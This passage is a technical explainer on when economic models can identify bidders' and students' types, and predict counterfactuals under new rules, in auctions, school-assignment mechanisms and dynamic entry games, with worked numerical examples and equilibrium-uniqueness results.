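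v = b + ((1 − c)/(n − 1)) × G(b)/g(b).

In the example this is (2 − c)b, so second-price revenue without a reserve is (2 − c)/6. It can be anything from just above 1/6 to 1/3, depending on c, which the analyst can't get from the bids.

For any risk-neutral population, there is a risk-averse one that would bid identically, but the reverse isn't true. Campo and colleagues prove that any bid distribution meeting some smoothness conditions fits this family for some c, including a smoothed version of the bunched bids that no risk-neutral population could have produced. An analyst who allows for risk aversion therefore can't use the check that inferred values rise with bids.

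Donald and Paarsch had concluded in an earlier paper that c was identified. Campo and colleagues explain that this result depends on holding the range of possible values fixed. If the analyst knows that the highest value in the population is 1, then a highest bid of 1/2 does imply c = 0, but few sellers are likely to know the highest value.

### Bidders who would learn from each other

The formula also assumes private values, meaning that a bidder's valuation doesn't depend on what rivals know. Values are *common* if a bidder would change their valuation on learning a rival's information. This is likely with drilling rights, for example, where each firm has done its own survey of the same ground.

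Suppose two risk-neutral firms bid for a tract in a first-price auction. Each has a survey result between 0 and 1, with all results equally likely, and the tract is worth the average of the two results to whichever firm wins it. If the rival bids half its survey result, a firm with result x that bids b wins whenever the rival's result is below 2b. In those cases the rival's result averages b, so the tract is worth (x + b)/2 on average. The firm expects

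2b × ((x + b)/2 − b) = b(x − b),

which is largest at b = x/2. So both firms bid half of their survey result, and the analyst once again sees bids spread evenly between 0 and 1/2.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Quang Vuong showed in 1996 that for any model with common values, some model with private values leads to the same bids. Athey and Haile give a short proof in *Empirical Models of Auctions* (2006). When values are common, the analyst's formula gives what the object would be worth to a bidder, on average, if the strongest rival had equally favourable information. A bidder with that number as a private value would make the same bid. In the example, if both firms have result x, the tract is worth x, and doubling the bid gives x.

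With no reserve, a second-price auction earns 1/3 in both cases, so an analyst who wrongly assumes private values predicts this correctly. The prediction fails with a reserve of 1/2, because a firm wins at the reserve price only when its rival's survey result is too low to justify a bid, and this lowers the tract's expected value. If firms bid only when their result is at least s, a firm with exactly s that wins at the reserve gets a tract worth (s + s/2)/2 = 3s/4 on average. It breaks even at s = 2/3, so firms with results between 1/2 and 2/3 stay out, although bidders with private values in that range would have taken part. Above 2/3, firms bid their survey result. The seller earns 1/2 with probability 4/9, an average of 7/9 with probability 1/9, and otherwise nothing, for an expected revenue of 0.309.

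| | Private values, risk-neutral | Private values, square-root utility | Common values, risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bids in the old first-price auction | Even on [0, 1/2] | Even on [0, 1/2] | Even on [0, 1/2] |
| Second-price revenue, no reserve | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| Second-price revenue, reserve of 1/2 | 0.417 | 0.287 | 0.309 |

With common values, the best reserve is 0.30, which earns 0.360. A reserve of 1/2, which is best with private values, earns less in this case than having no reserve.

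Laffont and Vuong's result holds the number of bidders fixed. Haile, Hong and Shum (2004), in *Nonparametric Tests for Common Values in First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions*, use changes in that number to tell the two cases apart. When values are common, winning against many rivals suggests a lower value than winning against one, because it means that all of them had less favourable information. The values the analyst infers from the formula should therefore fall as the number of bidders rises if values are common, and stay the same if values are private.

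Suppose, for instance, that a tract is worth the average of three firms' survey results, and that sometimes one of the firms can't take part, for reasons unrelated to the tract. For a firm with a result of 0.60 in a two-firm auction, the formula gives the tract's expected worth when the rival also has 0.60. The absent firm's result is unknown and averages 0.50, so the formula gives (0.60 + 0.60 + 0.50)/3 = 0.567. In a three-firm auction, the third firm's result must be 0.60 or less, so it averages 0.30, and the formula gives 0.500. Over all survey results, the average inferred value falls from 0.500 with two firms to 0.417 with three.

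Comparing the bids themselves wouldn't work, because extra competition also changes how much bidders shade their bids. Bids can rise or fall with the number of bidders in either case.

Haile and colleagues applied the test to two kinds of timber auction run by the US Forest Service. In "scaled" sales, bidders offer a price per unit of timber. People had often argued that private values fit these sales well, and the researchers consistently found no evidence of common values in them. In lump-sum sales, where the case for common values had seemed stronger, the evidence was mixed.

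Even if we clearly found common values, we couldn't recover the types. In an example from Athey and Haile (2001), three bidders compete in an ascending auction, where the price rises until only one remains. The object is worth the average of the three bidders' signals in one version, while in the other the lowest signal has a weight of 1/3, the middle one 1/6 and the highest 1/2. The prices at which the two losers drop out have the same distribution in both versions, and the winner never drops out, so the observed prices can't distinguish the versions. Yet the object is worth 0.500 on average in the first version and 0.542 in the second, and the seller's best reserve price also differs.

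### Students who may or may not be telling the truth

The same difficulty arises in school assignment, where the actions are ranked lists of schools. *Playing on a Level Field* (2018) describes the Boston mechanism round by round. Each student applies to the school they ranked first. A school with too many applicants chooses among them by priority or lottery, and its offers are final. Rejected students then apply to their second choice, if it still has seats, and so on. A student rejected by a popular first choice may find that their second choice is already full, so they can sometimes do better by ranking a safer school first.

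Peysakhovich and colleagues consider three students and three schools, A, B and C, which we can take to have one seat each. A student gets 5 from their favourite school, 4 from their second favourite and 0 from their least favourite. Suppose all three students prefer A to B and B to C, and lotteries settle ties. Nobody gains by listing C early, so each student only has to choose whether to list A or B first.

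| The other two students' first choices | Average payoff from listing A first | Average payoff from listing B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | 3 | 4 |
| A and B | 2.5 | 2 |
| B and B | 5 | 3 |

For example, if one of the other two students lists A and the other lists B, a student who lists A wins the lottery for it half the time. Otherwise the student goes to C because B is also taken, so the average is 2.5.

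If everyone listed A, each student would do better by switching to B, and if everyone listed B, each would do better by switching to A. When students all use the same strategy, equilibrium therefore requires randomising. Let p be the probability of listing A first. A student is willing to randomise only if both lists have the same average payoff:

3p² + 5p(1 − p) + 5(1 − p)² = 4p² + 4p(1 − p) + 3(1 − p)².

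This simplifies to 2 − 3p = 0, so p = 2/3. The analyst sees two-thirds of students listing A first and a third listing B first, although they all have the same tastes.

The lists would have the same distribution if two-thirds of students truly preferred A, a third preferred B, and everybody told the truth. This is also an equilibrium. Students who prefer A get 3 from either list, as in the table, so they have no reason to lie. Students who prefer B average 3.67 by telling the truth and 2.67 by listing A first. The two populations and every mixture in between are observationally equivalent, so the share q of students who truly prefer A could be anything from 2/3 to 1.

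Suppose the district is considering *random serial dictatorship*, in which students go in a random order and each takes their favourite remaining school. Reporting truthfully is then always best, because no student can do better than getting their favourite remaining school. The district wants to know how the change would affect the students' total payoff and how many more would report truthfully.

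If tastes are identical, one student gets 5, one gets 4 and one gets 0 under either procedure. The total is always 9, so welfare does not change. The one-third of students who had been listing B strategically would start reporting their true preferences.

If the students were truthful all along, the Boston mechanism gave A and B to students who liked them best whenever the three did not all have the same favourite, for a total of 10. This happens two-thirds of the time, so the average total is 9.67. Under random serial dictatorship, the first two students in line may both prefer A while the third prefers B. The second then takes B from the third, who wanted it more, and the total is 9. The average falls to 9.44, a loss of 2/9, with no increase in truthful reporting.

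For shares in between, the change in welfare is −2(1 − q)² and the rise in truthful reporting is q − 2/3. So the analyst can say that the switch won't raise total welfare in this example, but not whether it will lower it. A district that wants the switch to make reporting more truthful can't tell from the old lists whether anyone is misreporting.

In *Demand Analysis using Strategic Reports*, Agarwal and Somaini (2018) studied school assignment in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which used a Boston-type procedure. They estimate that 83% of students got the school they listed first but only 72% got their true favourite, because families avoided listing competitive schools. They compared the procedure with deferred acceptance, in which schools hold places provisionally until all the applications are in, so that listing a popular school first is safe. The result depended on how families were assumed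 to behave. If they were responding optimally, the average student was better off under the existing procedure, by the equivalent of 0.08 miles, but if they were telling the truth, deferred acceptance was better.

Assuming truthfulness makes the Boston mechanism look better in the three-student example, but made it look worse in Cambridge. An analyst therefore can't correct the error by assuming it goes in a known direction. Assuming that every family is strategic isn't safe either. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) notes that families may differ in how sophisticated they are, and it is often unclear whether they play the equilibrium the analyst has in mind.

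### What restores identification

In most of these cases, the analyst needs something that changes how people play without changing their types. This is an exclusion restriction, like the rival's costs that helped reveal a firm's beliefs about its rival.

In the school example, one year in which A had two seats would be enough to show whether tastes differ. A student who prefers A would then always list it first, since even against two rivals for A their payoff would average 4.67, more than B is worth to them. Everyone would therefore list A first if tastes are identical, while a third would still list B first if a third of students prefer it. Agarwal and Somaini prove more generally that preferences are identified if the choice environment varies enough, or if the analyst observes something that shifts students' preferences in a suitable way. The analyst still has to assume that families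 respond optimally to the change, and that the extra seat didn't make A more attractive or bring in different families.

Changes in the number of bidders can reveal attitudes to risk in a similar way. The two private-value populations both bid up to 0.50 against one rival, but against two rivals the risk-neutral bidders would bid up to 0.667 and the risk-averse ones up to 0.600. An analyst who assumes that the highest value doesn't depend on the number of bidders can therefore tell the two populations apart. Campo and colleagues prove that this kind of comparison identifies c in the family above. They apply their approach to US timber auctions, using differences between the tracts, and find that bidders were fairly risk-averse.

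But risk aversion could also explain the same evidence. Suppose the bidders are the risk-averse ones, but the analyst assumes they are risk-neutral. The formula then gives values of up to 1 in two-bidder auctions and up to 0.90 in three-bidder auctions. Haile and colleagues look for inferred values that fall as the number of bidders rises as a sign of common values, and their model assumes risk neutrality. So an analyst who knows how bidders feel about risk can use changes in competition to tell private from common values, and one who knows that values are private can use them to measure risk aversion. In this example, the highest bids alone aren't enough to do both.

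The number of bidders must also vary for reasons unrelated to what the object is worth. If better tracts attract more bidders, inferred values may rise with competition and hide the effect of common values. Athey and Haile suggest better sources of variation, such as sellers' limits on who may take part, field experiments, and online auctions that stay open for different lengths of time. *Identification in Auctions with Truncated Transaction Prices* (2025) finds that variation in the number of potential bidders gives point identification when a reserve price truncates the recorded prices, but generally leaves a finite set of possibilities when bidders' entry decisions truncate them.

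More detailed bid records can help even when competition doesn't vary. Suppose half of the objects on sale are ordinary, with values uniform on [0,1], and half are fine, with values uniform on [1,2]. The two bidders can tell which is which, but the analyst can't. A bid of 1.20 for a fine object comes from a value of 1.40. An analyst who pools all the auctions and applies the formula gets 1.90, because most of the lower bids that seem to compete with this one were for ordinary objects. If the records include both bids from each auction, the analyst can detect the problem, because the two bids tend to be high together or low together. *Identification and Estimation of Risk Aversion in First-Price Auctions* (2016) uses this dependence to recover the distribution of bids for each kind of object, then applies an exclusion restriction to recover risk aversion and values.

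For common values, it helps to find out later what the object was worth. Athey and Haile's survey describes how Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter combined bids for offshore oil leases with records of what each tract eventually produced to recover how bidders' information was related to the true value. Information about the buyers can also be enough. Gimenes and Guerre (2019), in *Nonparametric identification of an interdependent value model with buyer covariates*, assume that a bidder's signal combines characteristics the analyst can observe with others the analyst can't. Under a testable condition, first-price bids then identify the model for every possible signal, as predicting second-price revenue requires.

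None of these methods can recover the values of people who never bid. To learn those values, the seller would have to hold some auctions with no reserve, which means trying the new rules instead of predicting play under them.

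## Predictions that hold even when types are not identified

In the reserve-price auctions discussed earlier, the analyst could predict what a higher reserve would earn without knowing the values of people who never bid. In general, the analyst needs to know only the features of the model that the prediction depends on. Jacob Marschak made this point in the same 1953 essay in which he discussed the effect of a new tax, and in 2010 the economist James Heckman named it Marschak's maxim. *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models* (Canen and Song, 2026) uses the idea to work out when an analyst can extrapolate from past outcomes in a game without estimating payoffs.

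A prediction is identified if every model observationally equivalent to the true one gives the same prediction. To check this, the analyst can take a change in payoffs that does not affect behaviour under the old rules and see whether it affects behaviour under the new ones.

Economists have worked this out most fully for dynamic models, in which today's choice affects tomorrow's options. The unknowns in these models are usually costs and other payoffs, which correspond to bidders' values in an auction.

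### Different payoffs, same behaviour

Suppose a firm decides from time to time whether to be in a market. It pays c to enter, earns a profit of π a year while it is in, and receives a scrap value of v when it leaves. At each decision it has a random private gain or loss from each option, so firms in the same position sometimes choose differently. It discounts the future at an annual rate ρ. The analyst knows ρ and sees when firms enter and leave, but observes nothing else.

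Blevins and Jeong (2026), in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games*, note that for any number b, adding ρb to the yearly profit and b to both the entry cost and the scrap value leaves every choice probability unchanged. This works like a deposit of b that the firm pays on entering, earns interest on at rate ρ and gets back on leaving. If the firm stays for T years, the interest is worth b(1 − e^(−ρT)) at the time of entry and the refund is worth be^(−ρT). These add up to b, so the deposit costs the firm nothing.

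With ρ at 5%, for example, these three sets of payoffs lead to identical behaviour:

| | Yearly profit | Entry cost | Scrap value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs A | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Payoffs B (b = 10) | 2.5 | 20 | 10 |
| Payoffs C (b = −10) | 1.5 | 0 | −10 |

A negative scrap value is a cost of leaving, such as the cost of cleaning up a site. The analyst couldn't tell which set is right, no matter how many entries and exits they observed.

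Analysts usually address this with a *normalisation*, which means fixing an unknown payoff at a convenient value. A common choice is to set the scrap value to zero, which leaves only payoffs A. The normalisation doesn't affect how well the model fits, but whether it is harmless depends on the policy.

Suppose the government pays 4 to every firm that enters. The entry costs become 6, 16 and −4. Payoffs B are still payoffs A plus a deposit of 10, and payoffs C are still payoffs A minus one, so all three sets continue to imply the same behaviour as each other. The effect of the subsidy is identified. In symbols, the new entry cost is c + b − s for a subsidy of s, whether the analyst adds the deposit before or after subtracting the subsidy. (The analyst does need to express the subsidy in the same units as the payoffs, which is easier if some profits are observable in money.)

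Now suppose that the government instead pays half of the entry cost. The cost to the firm becomes 5 with payoffs A, 10 with payoffs B and 0 with payoffs C. With payoffs B, a firm pays 10 to enter but still gets the interest and refund on a deposit of 10, so it behaves like a firm with payoffs A that can enter for free. With payoffs C, entry was already free, so nothing changes. The policy is therefore equivalent to a payment of 5, 10 or 0, depending on which payoffs the analyst assumed. In general the payment is (c + b)/2, and the analyst has no evidence about b.

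If the analyst could learn from firms' invoices how much money half the entry cost is, this would become a fixed payment, and the problem would go away.

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, show that a normalisation can lead to badly wrong conclusions. They simulated a firm facing strong, medium or weak demand, and assumed that the analyst knows its profit before fixed costs at each level of demand. They then estimated the other payoffs twice, once with the scrap value set to zero and once with the fixed cost of operating set to zero.

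| | True payoffs | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Fixed cost per period | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Chance of entering when demand is weak | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| The same, with a fixed subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| The same, with 10% off the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

The two policies are really the same, since 10% of 9 is 0.9. But if the analyst sets the scrap value to zero, the estimated entry cost is negative, so taking 10% off it acts as a small tax, and the analyst predicts less entry. If the analyst instead sets the fixed cost to zero, 10% off the estimated entry cost is worth 11.35, and the analyst predicts that firms will enter and exit constantly. For example, the predicted chance that a firm stays in when demand is medium falls from 81% to 0.4%, when it would actually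 fall to 70%.

### Which policy changes have identified effects

The deposit is one case of a more general shift. Let x be the firm's state, such as whether it is in the market and how strong demand is, and let β be the value today of 1 received next period. Choose any number b(x) for each state, and add

b(x) − βE[b(x′) | x, a]

to the payoff from action a in state x, where x′ is next period's state. The second term cancels the average extra value the firm will have next period, so every action in state x becomes more valuable by the same b(x), and the firm's choice doesn't change. With two actions and four states, for instance, there are eight payoffs but only four choice probabilities to infer them from, which leaves one free number for each state. This is so even though the analyst is assumed to know β and the distribution of the random gains and losses.

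Suppose a policy multiplies the payoff from action a in state x by h(a, x), adds fixed amounts to payoffs, or changes how the state evolves. Its effect on behaviour is identified if, for every b, there is some b* such that

h(a, x){b(x) − βE[b(x′) | x, a]} = b*(x) − βE*[b*(x′) | x, a]

for every action and state, where E* uses the new probabilities of moving between states. In other words, a shift that made no difference before the policy must still make no difference after it. Fixed amounts don't appear in the condition at all. The analyst can check the condition without knowing the payoffs, because it involves only the policy, β and the transition probabilities.

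| Policy change | Is its effect on behaviour identified? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Add fixed amounts to payoffs | Yes | b* = b |
| Multiply all payoffs by λ | Yes | b* = λb |
| Forbid an action, leaving the states and their evolution alone | Yes | b* = b for the remaining actions |
| Multiply the payoff from one action only | No | The shifts for different actions no longer match |
| Give one group another group's payoff from one action | No | Each group has its own b |
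| Change how the state evolves | Not usually | E* differs from E |

In 2010, Victor Aguirregabiria proved the result for fixed amounts when people choose between two actions and the problem has a final period. In 2014, Aguirregabiria and Junichi Suzuki, and separately Andriy Norets and Xun Tang, extended it to problems with no final period. Both pairs also showed that the effects of changing how the state evolves are generally not identified. Peter Arcidiacono and Robert Miller (2020) covered choices among more than two actions and environments that change over time. Kalouptsidi and colleagues then derived conditions for identifying the effects of almost any policy change. They also proved that fixed additions, and changes to the level or scale of all payoffs together, are the only payoff changes whose effects are identified for all transition probabilities.

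It can also help to assume that entry costs, fixed costs and scrap values don't vary with demand. Then b can depend only on whether the firm is in the market, so a change in how demand evolves doesn't affect E[b(x′) | x, a]. In the simulation above, making all three demand levels equally likely in every period raises the chance of entering under weak demand from 73% to 87% with either normalisation. This prediction relies on the assumption that costs and scrap values don't vary with demand, which the analyst can't confirm from entry and exit alone.

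Predicting welfare is harder than predicting behaviour. The shift raises the firm's value by b(x) before the policy and by b*(x) after it, so the firm's gain is identified only if the two are equal, as they are for a fixed subsidy. If a policy doubles all payoffs, b*(x) is 2b(x), so the analyst can predict what the firm will do but not how much better off it will be.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also tried this on real planting decisions on US farmland. One version of their model assumed that choosing not to plant involves no switching cost. The other used resale prices, which they treated as a field's value in each state, so b(x) was no longer free. The average cost of replanting a field that had crops the year before was $722 an acre in the first version and $1,229 in the second, and a statistical test rejected the zero-cost assumption. Both versions predicted the same long-run response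 of land use to crop returns. But when they raised the cost of replanting, roughly as a fertiliser tax would, the two versions predicted changes in opposite directions.

Resale prices also have problems, because the fields that people sell may not be typical and a price equals an owner's valuation only under further assumptions about the market. An analyst without such data may still have to assume a value for some payoff. *Choosing What to Calibrate and What to Estimate in Structural Models* (2026) offers a way to choose which one, so that a small error in the assumed value changes the prediction of interest as little as possible.

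### Why the results weaken in games

In *On the non-identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete games*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2017) argue that predictions in dynamic games are not identified even when the corresponding predictions for a single decision maker are. The single-firm results still apply to one firm's best reply if its rivals' behaviour stays fixed. But a subsidy usually changes rivals' behaviour, which changes how the state evolves from the firm's point of view.

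To see how this can spoil even a fixed subsidy, suppose a firm's entry cost and scrap value may depend on whether its rival is in the market, perhaps because the rival would be the natural buyer of its equipment. Let ρ be 5% again. While the firm is in, an active rival leaves at a rate of 10% a year, and an absent rival enters at a rate of 20% a year. Now change the firm's payoffs so that being in the market together with the rival is worth 10 more than before:

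- When the rival is in, the firm's entry cost and scrap value both rise by 10.
- When both firms are in, the firm's yearly profit rises by 1.5. Of this, 0.5 is interest, and 1 makes up for the chance that the rival leaves and the extra 10 disappears.
- When the firm is alone, its yearly profit falls by 2, which cancels the chance that the rival enters and the firm gains 10.

These changes make no difference to behaviour under the old rules. But if a fixed subsidy to both firms then doubles the absent rival's entry rate to 40%, the chance of gaining 10 becomes worth 4 a year, while the firm's profit is still only 2 lower. A firm that is alone in the market is then 2 a year better off with the changed payoffs than with the original ones, so it has more reason to stay. The two sets of payoffs, which the analyst couldn't tell apart in the old data, now lead to different predictions.

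If entry costs and scrap values can't depend on the rival, only the simple deposit is left, and its interest is the same whatever the rival does. Blevins and Jeong make this assumption in their two-firm model, so the possible equilibria under a fixed subsidy are the same for every b. There may still be more than one equilibrium.

### Bounding predictions that are not identified

When a prediction depends on a payoff that the analyst doesn't know, the analyst can report the range of predictions instead of picking a normalisation. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show how to do this for a single decision maker:

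1. Write down restrictions on payoffs that seem safe, such as that costs aren't negative.
2. Consider every set of payoffs that satisfies them and fits the old choice probabilities.
3. For each set, apply the policy and work out the new behaviour.
4. Report the lowest and highest values of the outcome of interest.

A computer can search directly for the two extremes instead of trying every set of payoffs. When the outcome is a single number, every value between them is also possible. The researchers also show how to calculate, from the old data, the number of independent ways the predicted choice probabilities can vary. If that number is zero, the prediction is identified even though the payoffs aren't.

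In one example, a government pays 20% of a firm's entry cost. The true entry cost is 5, so the subsidy is worth 1, but the analyst doesn't know either amount.

| What the analyst assumes | Change in the long-run chance of being in the market | Change in the firm's value |
|---|---|---|
| Staying out pays nothing, profits before fixed costs are known, and costs aren't negative | −12.4 to 0 points | 0 to 1.82 |
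| Also, profits rise with demand, and entering costs more than one period's profit but less than a lifetime's | −12.4 to −3.4 points | 0.45 to 1.82 |
| Also, scrap values don't vary with demand | −12.4 to −4.2 points | 0.64 to 1.82 |
| Truth | −6.4 points | 0.95 |

The 20% entry subsidy reduces the time firms spend in the market, because firms leave more readily when coming back is cheaper. Under only the weakest assumptions, the entry cost could be zero, in which case the subsidy would have no effect. Under all the assumptions, the entry cost must be between 3.33 and 10, so the subsidy is worth between 0.67 and 2. These bounds also rule out the usual normalisation, which sets the scrap value to zero, because that would require an entry cost of 0.5.

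Kalouptsidi and colleagues then returned to a 2007 study by Sanghamitra Das, Mark Roberts and James Tybout, which compared three ways of subsidising exports from Colombia. The 2007 study set scrap values to zero and assumed that entry and fixed costs don't vary with market conditions. It found that subsidising export revenue brought in the most extra revenue per peso spent, followed by subsidising fixed costs, then entry costs. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used the same data on 64 knitting mills from 1981 to 1991, but replaced those assumptions with the ones in the table above.

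| Subsidy | Extra export revenue per peso, weakest assumptions | Adding the limits on profits and entry costs | Adding constant scrap values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of export revenue | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| 28% of fixed costs | 11.6 to 17.1 | 11.7 to 13.3 | 11.9 to 12.6 |
| 25% of entry costs | 6.1 to 13.2 | 7.9 to 12.9 | 8.9 to 9.4 |

The return on the revenue subsidy is identified even though the subsidy is a percentage, because the analyst observes revenue and can calculate 2% of it. The middle column is enough to rank the revenue subsidy first. To rank the entry subsidy last, the analyst also has to assume that scrap values don't vary with market conditions. If scrap values are higher when export revenue is low, an entry subsidy encourages low-revenue mills to enter and exit while high-revenue mills stay, and it could then do better than a fixed-cost subsidy.

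These ranges don't account for the sampling uncertainty that comes from having few mills. Even under all the assumptions, the 90% confidence intervals run from 11.0 to 13.7 for the fixed-cost subsidy and from 5.0 to 13.6 for the entry subsidy. So the data give only weak support for ranking one subsidy above the other, even if scrap values are constant.

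## Whether the new game has a unique equilibrium

The usual method also assumes that the new game has only one equilibrium. People who call an equilibrium unique can mean different things, and four claims are easy to confuse:

- Unique strategies: the game has only one equilibrium, so the analyst gets one prediction about everything. This is the assumption itself.
- Unique outcomes: the game has several equilibria, but they agree on what the analyst wants to know. If a market has room for one firm and two could enter, either might be the one that does. As long as they don't randomise, the analyst can predict the number of firms without knowing which firm it will be.
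- Uniqueness within a class: only one equilibrium has some further property, such as all players using the same strategy. The prediction is then only as good as the reason for expecting that property.
- Uniqueness in the old game: the rules that produced the data allowed only one equilibrium. This helps with recovering types, but it doesn't carry over to the new rules.

A unique equilibrium under the old rules doesn't guarantee a unique equilibrium under the new ones. For example, with two bidders and values uniform on [0,1], a first-price auction has one equilibrium, but a second-price auction has infinitely many.

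### The many equilibria of the second-price auction

With no reserve price, truthful bidding earns the seller 1/3 on average, while the equilibrium mentioned earlier, in which one bidder always bids 1 and the other always bids 0, earns nothing. There is an equilibrium between these two for every threshold t between 0 and 1. The bidders, Alice and Bob, each bid their own value when it is above t. If Alice's value is below t, she bids t, and if Bob's is below t, he bids 0.

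Neither can gain by changing strategy. When Bob's value is below t, he could win only by paying at least t, which is more than the object is worth to him. When Alice's value is below t, she wins only if Bob bids 0, and then she pays nothing. The seller's expected revenue is (1 − t³)/3:

| Threshold t | Expected revenue |
|---|---|
| 0 (truthful bidding) | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.292 |
| 0.8 | 0.163 |
| 1 | 0 |

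So even an analyst who knows the type distribution perfectly can say only that revenue could be anywhere from 0 to 1/3. Blume, Heidhues and colleagues describe equilibria of this kind for second-price auctions of one or more identical objects in *All Nash Equilibria of the Multi-Unit Vickrey Auction* (2006). They point out that the threshold equilibria survive any change in the distribution of values, so better data on types can't rule them out.

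The usual prediction of 1/3 therefore relies on a *refinement*, a rule for discarding some equilibria as implausible. Here the rule is that nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy, one that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. If Bob values the object at 0.60, bidding 0 never earns him more than bidding 0.60, and it earns him less if Alice bids 0.20. Truthful bidding is the only equilibrium that survives. In *Equilibrium*, Hartline (2013) defends the rule by arguing that the other equilibria are fragile. If Bob did bid his value, Alice would no longer want to bid 1.

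This is a sensible rule for strangers bidding once. It is less convincing if the same few dealers meet every week. Alice and Bob could then take turns bidding 1 and 0, and neither could gain in any single auction by breaking the agreement. The same agreement would be hard to keep in a first-price auction, because Alice would have to bid close to 0 to get the object cheaply, and Bob could then outbid her. A seller who worries about collusion should be wary of a prediction that excludes it by assumption.

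A reserve price can make the refinement unnecessary. Blume and Heidhues (2004), in *All equilibria of the Vickrey auction*, show that with three or more bidders and any effective reserve price, truthful bidding is the only equilibrium, except that bidders with values below the reserve stay out. Alice won't bid when her value is below the reserve, because she might have to pay it. The other bidders then have a chance of winning, so they compete with each other by bidding their values. Alice might have to pay what they bid, so she stops bidding above her value.

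This argument fails with only two bidders. Suppose the reserve is 1/2. Alice bids 1 whenever her value exceeds the reserve, and Bob bids exactly 1/2 whenever his does. Bob wins only when Alice stays out, and the winner always pays the reserve. This is an equilibrium, and it earns 1/2 in three-quarters of auctions, or 0.375 on average, compared with 0.417 under truthful bidding. That gap is much smaller than the one between 0 and 1/3 without a reserve, so the reserve makes the prediction safer even with two bidders.

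### Conditions that guarantee a single equilibrium

If an analyst can prove that the new game has only one equilibrium, there is no need to argue about which of several is plausible. The simplest proof uses strict dominance. If every type of every player has an action that is strictly best whatever the others do, the only equilibrium is for each type to play that action. Sometimes only one player needs such an action. In the earlier entry game with d = 2, a firm with t = 3 always enters, so a rival with t = 1 stays out, and the equilibrium is unique. In the second-price auction, bidding one's value is only weakly dominant. Other bids do equally well against many rival bids, which makes the other equilibria possible.

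When players choose amounts, such as output or investment, Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, gives a condition based on the slopes of their payoffs. Let sᵢ(x) be the rate at which player i's payoff rises with their own action when everyone's actions are x. Payoffs must be concave in a player's own action, meaning that each further unit adds less than the one before. There must also be positive weights wᵢ such that, for any two different sets of actions x and y,

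Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)(sᵢ(x) − sᵢ(y)) < 0.

Suppose there were two different equilibria, x and y. At x, player i can't gain by moving towards yᵢ, so sᵢ(x)(yᵢ − xᵢ) ≤ 0. At y, player i can't gain by moving towards xᵢ, so sᵢ(y)(xᵢ − yᵢ) ≤ 0. Adding these gives (xᵢ − yᵢ)(sᵢ(x) − sᵢ(y)) ≥ 0 for every player, which contradicts the condition.

Roughly, the condition requires each player's own action to affect its incentives more than its rivals' actions do. For example, suppose two firms choose outputs x and y, and the first earns x(1 − x − cy) while the second earns y(1 − y − cx). With equal weights, the condition holds if c is positive but less than 2. At c = 1, the only equilibrium has each firm producing 1/3. At c = 3, there are three equilibria: both firms produce 0.2, or either firm produces 0.5 while the other produces nothing.

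Another way to prove uniqueness is to show that best replies are a *contraction*, which means that they always bring different guesses about behaviour closer together. In the earlier entry model with standard normal private costs, a firm enters if a − dB exceeds its cost, where B is the rival's chance of entering. If d is 2 for both firms, a change of 0.10 in a firm's estimate of B changes its own probability of entering by at most 0.08, because the normal density is never above 0.4. If there were two equilibria, best replies would leave both unchanged, and so would the distance between them. But best replies shrink any such distance by at least 20%, so the distance must be zero and the two equilibria must be the same.

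With normal costs, this argument works for any d below about 2.5. *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium* (2025) applies it to a broad class of games with private types. Its condition allows some players to react strongly if others react weakly. With two players, for example, one may change their action by 1.5 for each unit change in the other's, as long as the other responds by at most about 0.6 per unit.

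### Auctions with one equilibrium

The first-price auction needs a different argument. If bidders' values are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the auction has exactly one equilibrium, in which all bidders use the same strategy. A proof from a 2013 paper by Shuchi Chawla and Jason Hartline uses the fact that a bidder's expected gain rises with their value at a rate equal to their probability of winning. For example, a bidder who wins 60% of the time expects to gain about 0.006 more if the object is worth 0.01 more to them.

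Suppose Alice and Bob bid the same at values of 0.4 and 0.7, but Alice bids more at every value in between. With a value of 0.5, Alice beats Bob even when his value is slightly higher, whereas Bob with that value loses to her even when hers is slightly lower. Alice therefore wins more often than Bob at each value in the interval, so her expected gain rises by more than his between 0.4 and 0.7. But at each end they make the same bid and win equally often, so their expected gains are equal there. This is a contradiction, so the strategies can't differ in this way. The full proof also covers intervals that reach the highest or lowest value. With more than two bidders, it treats everyone except Alice and Bob as a random reserve price.

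The result is weaker when bidders differ. Equilibrium bids then satisfy a set of differential equations, and *The Price of Stability for First Price Auction* (2022) explains that any multiple equilibria arise essentially from the boundary conditions, which fix where the bids start or end. Consistent with this, *Uniqueness of the equilibrium in first-price auctions* (Lebrun, 2006) proves uniqueness under a condition on the shape of the value distributions at their lower end. *Uniqueness in symmetric first-price auctions with affiliation* (McAdams, 2007) allows risk-averse bidders whose valuations depend on each other's information, but proves uniqueness only among equilibria in which bids rise with types and nobody randomises.

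A seller can also choose the new game from a family in which every game has only one equilibrium. *Mechanism Redesign* (Chawla, Hartline and Nekipelov, 2017) studies auctions for advertising positions on a web page, where higher bidders get positions that attract more clicks and advertisers pay their own bids. If bidders' values are drawn independently from the same distribution, each of these auctions has a unique equilibrium, which is symmetric.

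The analyst can then predict revenue without working out anyone's value. Suppose there are two advertisers, and the top position always gets a click while the lower one gets one with probability w. Expected revenue is (1 − w) times what the seller would earn by offering the top position alone, whatever the distribution of values. If w is 1/2 and the seller earns 1/6 per auction, removing the lower position will raise revenue to 1/3. With more positions and bidders, the prediction is a weighted sum of the ranked bids.

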